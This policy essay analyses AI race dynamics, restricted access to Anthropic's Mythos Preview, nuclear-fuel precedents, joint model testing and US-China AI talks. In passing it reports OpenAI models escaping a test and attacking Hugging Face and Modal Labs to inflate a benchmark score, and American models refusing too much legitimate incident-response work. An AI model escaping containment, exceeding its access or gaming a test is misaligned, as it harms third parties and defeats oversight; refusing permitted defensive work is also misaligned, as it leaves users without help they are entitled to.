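Suppose that everyone's capability is known and the leader is ahead of the second team by a gap Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can win only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. Winning that way is worth about *s* − Δ to the follower, since that is the chance that its AI works. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The follower has no reason to undercut the leader if

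*s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − Δ, which gives *s* ≤ Δ/*e*

If the leader takes more precautions than this, the follower undercuts it, and the leader then cuts its own precautions to get back in front. This continues until

leader's safety = min(1, Δ/*e*)

With enmity at 0.5, a gap of 0.2 between leader and follower gives the leader a safety level of 0.4. The follower could win by cutting its own safety level to 0.2, but a 20% chance of success is worth no more to it than the leader's victory (0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2). If the gap shrinks to 0.1, the leader's safety level falls to 0.2, so the chance of disaster rises from 60% to 80%. At any gap of 0.5 or more, the leader can take every precaution.

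A new developer that is 0.7 behind the leader therefore changes nothing, while one that narrows the gap from 0.2 to 0.1 makes the leader much more reckless. Most government-funded national models so far are probably far behind, but Chinese developers are much closer to the frontier. If American pressure sends them foreign customers and money, that could affect safety more than dozens of national projects.

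Pressure that produces no new developer can still do harm by raising enmity. With a gap of 0.2, the leader's safety falls from 0.8 to 0.4 when enmity (*e*) rises from 0.25 to 0.5. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust between nations, sharing technology and merging rival teams into joint projects. Export controls probably raise China's enmity, but they may also widen the gap, which lets the leader be more careful. It is hard to tell which effect is larger, because nobody has a good way to measure enmity.

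The model greatly simplifies real competition by assuming that each team chooses its safety level once, that one winner takes everything, and that precautions always slow a team down. A real developer may find that some precautions pay for themselves, because customers want AI systems that do what they are told.

### More teams, and what they know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the overall risk when each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ. A high μ means skill matters more than cutting corners. With μ = 1 and *e* = 0.5, their formulas give the following chances of disaster.

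| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Extra teams increase the danger in all three cases, except when teams know only their own capability and μ is high. Only weak teams take risks then, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are many teams. At μ = 6, the chance of disaster is about 2% with two teams and 0.5% with five.

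The teams are safest when they know nothing, which counts against having inspectors report how capable each developer's models are. But Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find that secrecy makes a slowdown harder to sustain. In their model, two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, and a disaster becomes possible once the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research. If each firm can see the other speed up, it can respond at once, so neither gains much by breaking a slowdown. A firm that can hide its newest model until release can build a lead before its rival reacts.

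The results differ largely because the teams in the 2013 model choose once and cannot respond to each other. Real developers respond to each other constantly, so Fudenberg and Koh's result is the better guide to whether inspection would help.

Their model also suggests that firms might slow down without a government order. Two firms that care only about profit both race when the risk is low. When it is high, slowing down is an equilibrium and racing is not. At levels in between, either can happen. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds instead that players race however large the catastrophe would be. It assumes that the winner gains a large advantage, whereas Fudenberg and Koh let a follower catch up with a leader that has paused. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing is not in a country's interest, partly because it makes opponents more likely to race.

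Even in the slowdown that Fudenberg and Koh model, a firm that is behind continues at full speed until it catches up. A country starting its own project would presumably do the same. In their model, this adds no risk until the country catches up, because the danger depends only on the most capable system. But it can add to the risk of misuse sooner, because a criminal can use any model that is good enough and has weak safeguards.

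### Project Glasswing and the organisations left outside

Anthropic faced this problem with Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Because the model could also help people exploit such flaws, Anthropic did not release it to the public. On 7 April 2026, the company announced *Project Glasswing*, which gave the model to selected defenders so that they could repair important software before attackers had similar tools.

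The eleven outside launch partners were all American, and included Apple, Microsoft, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Foreign diplomats expressed frustration to Kerry that only American participants could join at first.

Europeans still benefited from some of the work. Mythos found flaws in Linux and in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, and anyone could install the fixes. But a bank in Frankfurt also runs software that nobody else uses, and it needed access to Mythos to check that software with it.

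The European Commission met Anthropic for a technical briefing and wanted European banks and companies to be able to test their defences with Mythos, according to Banking Exchange. TechRadar's *EU to talk with Anthropic over access to Mythos AI Model* reported that the Commission also planned to send officials to San Francisco to ask for access. In late May the European Central Bank summoned the banks it supervises to discuss the risks from Mythos, though it had no access to the model (ActuIA's *AI & Banks* (2026)).

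The White House also influenced who was admitted. According to The Next Web, for several weeks it blocked Anthropic's proposal to add about 70 organisations. TechRadar reports that American officials cited security risks. A bank that had not been admitted could not tell whether those risks were the only reason.

On 2 June Anthropic announced about 150 new participants, based in more than 15 countries. They reportedly included Samsung and NATO (9to5Mac, 2026). But ten days later the US government temporarily barred foreigners from the next version, Mythos 5. In October Anthropic folded Glasswing into a broader programme with three levels of access, for which security teams can apply.

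Early access was valuable because it would not stay exclusive for long. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted in June that many other companies would have similar models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. If so, the first partners had a head start of 8 to 14 months, and those admitted in June, almost two months later, had 6 to 12.

Anthropic had a good safety reason for limiting access to Mythos, but it still denied the model to others. The limits may also have kept out the wrong people, since China reportedly obtained access anyway, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank. At a G7 summit in France, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick proposed privileged access to the newest models for "trusted partners". That would have helped the bank in Frankfurt, but it would also have made the bank's defences depend on Germany's relations with Washington.

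A model's own safeguards can also exclude legitimate users. In July, OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into another company's network. That company had to use a Chinese model in its response because American frontier models refused too much of the work, according to a letter from five US senators (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026). The senators wanted clear public rules, not an end to all limits, because customers who cannot predict when they will lose access may adopt Chinese models as a precaution. Restrictions meant to limit a dangerous capability to careful users can therefore lead people to choose developers who impose fewer restrictions.

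### Agreements, releases and rules

Amodei's company, Anthropic, has acknowledged that it cannot arrange a slowdown alone. In a passage quoted by the Council on Foreign Relations, it said a slowdown would take "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries". Each additional developer makes a slowdown harder to arrange. If three developers each had an independent 90% chance of keeping an agreement, the chance that all of them kept it would be 73%. With eight developers, it would be 43%. In practice the chances are linked, because a developer that breaks an agreement gives the others a reason to break it too.

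A single open-weight release could also undo much of what an agreement achieved, because a developer cannot add a filter to downloaded copies, as Anthropic did to Fable 5. After the June order, CEPA expected Chinese systems, many with fewer guardrails, to match Fable 5 within months. Once a capable open-weight model is available, criminals can get it whatever precautions other developers take. Those precautions still matter for preventing accidents with the developers' own models, and a delay of even a few months gives defenders time to repair software.

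New developers may test their models less thoroughly, and not always by choice. In August 2026, leading American companies met with the government about a voluntary framework for frontier models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the government did not make the details public and that smaller laboratories objected. A laboratory in Seoul or Abu Dhabi that wanted to apply the same tests would have trouble finding out what they were.

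The US also has less influence over a country's safety rules if that country can do without American AI. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) describes how South Korea, Singapore and India put off choosing between the US and China, align with each selectively, and help connect competing systems of certification and auditing. This could weaken safety rules if countries compete for developers by asking less of them. It could also help with safety, because the US and China cannot easily verify each other's claims, and a capable country that deals with both may be a more credible auditor than either.

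### The case for several developers

If all the frontier developers answer to one government, that government can decide who in the world gets the best AI. Amodei partly shares this worry. He thinks AI will soon be too capable to entrust fully to governments or companies, and wants checks on both.

A dispute in early 2026 shows why those checks matter. Anthropic refused to let the US government use its software for domestic mass surveillance or in autonomous weapons. Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, then designated it a "supply chain risk", a label no American company had received before, according to CEPA. In such a dispute, rival developers let a government replace a company that refuses, but they also give foreign users an alternative if every company under that government's control complies.

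Relying on a few developers also means that one developer's failure can affect many users. If someone finds a way around the safeguards of a model that hospitals in fifty countries use, all of those hospitals are exposed at once. When the Galileo satellite navigation system had a week-long fault in 2019, phones could still find their location by using other satellites. Having several AI developers would give similar protection only if their models failed in different ways, which is less likely if they copy each other's methods or use the same cloud provider.

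Competition can improve safety too. Amodei describes a "race to the top", in which Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, recruits say they joined because of it, and other companies become more interested in doing the same. Amodei is an interested party, but if he is right, this benefit depends on a careful developer having rivals to influence.

The strongest evidence against relying on a trusted few is how they behaved in 2026. The OpenAI models that escaped in July attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Modal Labs, a computing company, to raise their score on a cybersecurity test (Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026)). Nobody had told the models to. Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Amodei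 writes that similar but less severe incidents happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. The White House accord that followed relied on what President Trump praised as "tremendous self-policing".

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should regulate itself and points out that Amodei's company, Anthropic, is winning the race he wants to slow. A limit on everyone's speed could protect its lead. Anthropic was also preparing to go public at a possible valuation above $2 trillion, while warning investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". These interests are a good reason to let someone other than Amodei set the limits, but they are not evidence that the present speed is safe.

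People who favour a small group can reply that the July attacks happened under intense competition, and that more developers would make the competition worse. They can also point out that METR, an independent evaluator, investigated the OpenAI incident and that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, whereas a dozen little-known laboratories might get far less scrutiny. But OpenAI was already one of the most closely watched companies in the world, and that did not prevent the attacks. Having few developers makes inspection easier, but someone still has to be able to act on what the inspectors find.

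### Disagreements about facts and about values

Evidence could settle part of this argument. Researchers can measure how far each follower is behind the frontier and check whether other companies release models like Mythos Preview by June 2027, as Anthropic predicted. Embedded evaluators may learn whether developers keep their promises when a competitor gets close. Researchers could also test, without waiting for a disaster, whether models from different developers tend to fail in the same way.

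Enmity depends partly on values. Amodei thinks it is essential that authoritarian states do not build powerful AI before democracies do, which amounts to giving *e* a high value between the US and China. A government in Velmark that distrusts both powers might care little which of them finishes first, and far more about how carefully they work. Better measurements of chips and models would not resolve that difference, though how each power treats its customers might change Velmark's mind.

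People also disagree about whether the worse danger is a catastrophe caused by an unsupervised developer or lasting control of AI by one government and a few companies. Someone more worried about such control could accept all of Armstrong and colleagues' results and still want a capable rival to exist. A European regulator could agree that Anthropic was right to restrict Mythos Preview and chose sensible partners, yet object that Europeans had no part in deciding which European banks could use it to defend themselves.

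## Arrangements that could keep safety rules working across rival systems

A bank in Frankfurt that wants to use the next Mythos Preview and an American official who wants to keep it from criminals could both accept written rules about who gets access and when that access may end, even if they disagree about who should lead in AI. Other proposals would make the supplier depend on its customers, have governments test models together, or set limits with China that inspectors can check.

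### Guaranteed access

An access guarantee is a binding promise by the leading power not to cut off its partners except under agreed rules. Velmark's might require 90 days' notice, written reasons and a review by an outside panel, with an older model staying available in the meantime. It would need an exception for emergencies, since a model that helps people attack hospitals should not stay online for 90 days. To discourage abuse of that exception, the rules could require any emergency suspension to apply to the supplier's own citizens too. A third party could also hold a copy of the model and give it to Velmark if the supplier broke the rules, as some software companies already arrange for their source code.

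The economic case for self-restraint comes from Clayton and colleagues, who find that a leading power can gain by limiting itself. American proposals don't go that far. Lutnick's privileged access for trusted partners and Amodei's coalition would both treat friendly countries better, but neither would oblige Washington to keep supplying them.

### What happened to guarantees of reactor fuel

Most nuclear power reactors need enriched uranium, which is 3% to 5% uranium-235, compared with 0.7% in natural uranium. Plants that enrich uranium for reactors can also enrich it for bombs, so the United States had a safety reason to want few such plants. In the 1960s it supplied nearly all the enriched uranium for reactors outside the communist countries, on condition that buyers used it peacefully.

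In July 1974 the US Atomic Energy Commission stopped signing new enrichment contracts because customers had already booked all its capacity. It also reclassified contracts for about 45 foreign reactors as conditional. The cause was a shortage rather than a political dispute, but it still left utilities with half-built reactors unsure of their fuel supply.

European enrichment plans were older than the closure. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands had signed the treaty behind their joint company, Urenco, in March 1970. France and several partners had founded another, Eurodif, in 1973, and the Soviet Union was already selling enrichment to Western Europe. The closure helped these suppliers find customers. It also affected Brazil, which agreed in June 1975 to buy West German reactors and enrichment technology that American companies could not offer. By the mid-1980s the United States had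 lost roughly half the market, though its higher prices and stricter export laws also contributed.

One of those laws overrode an explicit promise. In 1963 the United States had agreed to fuel India's Tarapur reactors for 30 years, and India had agreed to use only American fuel in them. India tested a nuclear explosive in 1974. Four years later Congress passed the law, which barred nuclear exports to countries that did not accept inspection of all their nuclear facilities. India refused, American deliveries ended, and France took over the supply in 1982. The United States had a serious safety reason for changing the rules, but it lost a customer and did not get the inspections it wanted.

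Some nuclear safety rules survived the spread of suppliers because the suppliers adopted them together. From 1975 the United States, the Soviet Union, France, West Germany and others met in London to agree on conditions for nuclear exports, so that buyers could not avoid inspection by changing supplier. Although the rules were looser than Washington wanted and did not stop the Brazilian deal, they show that rival suppliers can keep some common conditions while competing for customers.

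A later arrangement, an international fuel bank, gave buyers a reserve. In 2006 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, offered $50 million from the investor Warren Buffett towards the bank if governments added $100 million. The International Atomic Energy Agency opened it in Kazakhstan in 2017 and had stocked it with 90 tonnes of enriched uranium by the end of 2019, about enough to fill one large reactor. A country can buy from the bank at the market price, without giving up enrichment, if exceptional circumstances have interrupted its supply, it cannot get fuel elsewhere and it accepts international inspection.

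No country is known to have drawn on the bank. That does not mean it failed, but most buyers already had better protection because they could choose among several large suppliers. The bank also gave Iran too little reason to stop enriching. Iranian officials often recall that their country bought a stake in Eurodif in the 1970s and never received its enriched uranium, though Iran had cancelled much of its own nuclear programme after the 1979 revolution.

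An AI reserve would be harder to run than a uranium reserve because stored chips and models would soon be out of date, while uranium will still fuel a reactor in ten years. Handing over a stored copy of a dangerous model would also defeat the purpose of suspending it. A guarantee of continued service for older models avoids most of this problem and is probably the version a safety-minded supplier could most easily accept.

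### Making the supplier depend on its customers

A promise is easier to believe if breaking it would hurt whoever made it. Suppose the leading power would gain 10 by cutting off Velmark's region, but would lose 40 if the region retaliated by withholding a machine that only it makes. The leading power can expect to gain from a cut-off only if it thinks the chance of retaliation is below 25%. Retaliation would hurt the region too, so the leading power might reasonably guess that the chance is low.

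Japan's governing party proposed this approach in 2020 under the name "strategic indispensability". Europe's best example is ASML, the only company that makes the most advanced chipmaking machines. American AI companies need chips made with those machines. But ASML gets the machines' light sources from its subsidiary in California, so each side can stop production. Withholding new machines from TSMC would also hurt American AI companies only slowly, because TSMC's existing machines would keep running until they needed parts or servicing.

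Rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics, show both effects. In 2025 China responded to American tariffs by restricting rare earth exports, which cut supplies to the United States and other countries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The two governments then agreed on a trade truce, which now runs until 10 January 2027 (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). So the restrictions helped restrain Washington. But in September 2026 the White House was still trying to get shipments back to appropriate levels, and countries with no part in the tariff dispute had lost supplies. The US government also bought a stake in an American rare earth miner. Each use of a chokepoint gives the other side a reason to build a replacement, as happened with Huawei.

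Mutual dependence also doesn't create safety rules by itself. Europe could supply chipmaking machines for decades without learning anything about the models developers train on the resulting chips. It could ask for inspection rights in return, but it would have to threaten to withhold the machines, and Brookings advised middle powers to avoid that confrontation.

### Testing models together

Ten governments, not including China's, already cooperate on AI testing through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members in 2026 are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

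The group began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In July 2025, some members opposed renaming it (Yoo, 2025, *AI safety institutes remain focused despite politics, South Korean official says*). They accepted a new name without "safety" that December, at a meeting in San Diego. Britain became coordinator at the same meeting (British government, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*). NIST, the US standards agency, says one of its aims for the network is to "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", which makes inviting China awkward.

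The network's exercises have mostly been about testing methods. In the pilot, the American, British and Singaporean institutes gave Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, tests that included school mathematics, according to SG AISI's *A pilot testing exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*. The third exercise covered AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists nine participants, not including the United States.

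One part of that exercise tested two unnamed models, a large closed one and a smaller open-weight one, for fraud and leaks of private information in nine languages. In one kind of task, a user asks the agent to post messages from a file, and one message contains a password. The agent passes if it leaves the password out or asks the user what to do, and fails if it posts the password or refuses the harmless request. The AI Security Institute reported that the closed model passed about 57% of the time in its best language, and the open-weight model about 35%. In an earlier exercise that tested conversations, the best pass rate was about 99%. The models and tasks differed, so the drop is only a rough sign that agents are harder to make safe.

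Membership in the network does not seem to bring early access to frontier models. The British and American institutes have tested unreleased models from OpenAI and Anthropic under their own voluntary agreements with the companies, and Kenya's institute cannot use those agreements. The framework that the White House completed in August for testing models' hacking abilities is also voluntary (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). In July the network completed its first guide to best practice, which developers outside the ten countries could follow but cannot be required to.

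China has a partial counterpart in the China AI Safety and Development Association, which connects several Chinese research institutions. China's new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation is a diplomatic body and does not appear to run joint tests. The chair's statement at the July conference in Shanghai backed the organisation and called for stronger safeguards on frontier models, according to MLex's *China AI summit chair's statement backs global AI cooperation* (2026). Asia Times reports that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at the conference. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US China divide* describes a Chinese ambition to build an alternative structure for governing AI. It also reports broad agreement at the summer's meetings that the world needs independent evaluators beyond the government institutes.

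Some testing can work without rivals joining the same organisation. Anyone can download Chinese open-weight models, and the American institute published an evaluation of DeepSeek's in 2025. Testers also do not need to understand everything inside a model. Tran compares AI with medicines, which regulators approve after trials and then monitor, often without fully knowing how they work.

Incident reporting is less developed. The best precedent is the 1986 convention on early notification of nuclear accidents, which the Soviet Union and Western countries adopted five months after the Chernobyl disaster. It works partly because other countries can detect radiation that crosses their borders. But an AI laboratory that caught one of its models breaking into another company's computers might be able to hide the incident.

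### Limits that inspectors can check

A minimum agreement would cover only the dangers that rival governments fear most. The governments might ban training runs above a certain size without agreed safeguards, and let inspectors visit data centres to check. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. Inspectors would collect snapshots from random chips and repeat small parts of the training to see whether the developer's records were accurate.

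Suppose an operator secretly uses a share *f* of its declared chips for a forbidden training run, and inspectors check *n* chips at random. If every check is reliable, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If a tenth of the chips are involved, inspectors who check 30 at random have a 96% chance of finding at least one of them. If only a hundredth are involved, the chance falls to 26%, and inspectors would need to check about 300 chips to reach 95%.

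An undeclared data centre is a greater problem. Ten thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips, a 2022 design, can do about 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second in training. They would reach 10²⁵ operations in about a month and 10²⁴ in three days. A low limit therefore requires inspectors to find much smaller sites, and governments would have to keep lowering it as developers learned to get more from each operation. Tracking chips from the factory would help, and is easiest while TSMC makes almost all of them.

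A low limit on training compute also requires more countries to sign. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, published a draft treaty that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Training South Korea's A.X K1 took about twice that, so the country would have to give up training models of that size from scratch, even though A.X K1 is well behind the frontier.

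Arms control gives some grounds for hope. From 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union stationed inspectors outside each other's missile factories. The last major treaty, New START, allowed each side 18 inspections a year, but Russia suspended its participation in 2023 and the treaty expired in February 2026. Inspectors knew what missiles looked like and could count them. The 2004 agreement on GPS and Galileo signals was even easier to verify, because each side could measure the other's compliance by itself. Rules on AI would be harder to verify, because two data centres can look the same from outside while one answers customers' questions and the other trains a forbidden model.

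### What Washington and Beijing had agreed by December 2026

An earlier attempt at talks, in Geneva in May 2024, brought together American technical experts and Chinese political and foreign policy officials, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. The two governments agreed to try again after President Trump met Xi Jinping in Beijing in May 2026.

In September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials at talks in Manhattan. The talks excluded chip export controls, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (Global Times, 2026) reported that China's commerce ministry called them the first AI dialogue within the two countries' trade talks.

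Days later, at a summit in Washington, the leaders agreed on a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. Berkowitz notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other. In November, Bessent said the two countries would also use the dialogue to share testing methods, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

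Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without a human involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). President Biden and Xi had already agreed in 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The new pledge is broader, but it is easy to make because neither side has an obvious way to check the other's compliance. Bessent also called America's technological lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, and the United States had tightened its chip controls that week. The leaders expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

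The published terms include no limit on training and no inspections. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* argues that leaders can create a channel, but that a lasting process needs agencies able to evaluate models, define thresholds and follow up. A channel could still help if a model escaped from a laboratory in either country, though it does little about the race between them.

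### Which of these can survive more rival systems

Of these arrangements, shared testing depends least on having only a few AI developers. A dozen new developers would give the testing institutes more work, but the tests would remain valid, and the institutes can examine any open-weight model without permission. Testing alone is weak, however, because it does not stop a developer from releasing a model that fails.

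A verified agreement can also work between countries with rival AI systems, as Washington and Moscow showed when they inspected each other's missiles while building their own. Such an agreement becomes harder when more countries can make AI chips. National models trained on Nvidia hardware are a smaller obstacle than new chip suppliers whose output inspectors cannot count, so China's growing chip industry makes an early agreement more valuable.

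Mutual dependence can work without everyone using the same AI system, but only as long as the chokepoints last. Both sides have reason to replace them, so this arrangement is the most likely to weaken as states build more for themselves.

An access guarantee would still be useful with several suppliers, and competition would make each supplier's promise more believable. But its safety conditions would need consolidation first, because Velmark could escape them by switching to a good Chinese model. The nuclear suppliers dealt with that problem by agreeing on common export conditions. American and Chinese developers would have to do the same, and they could enforce the conditions only on hosted models and future releases.
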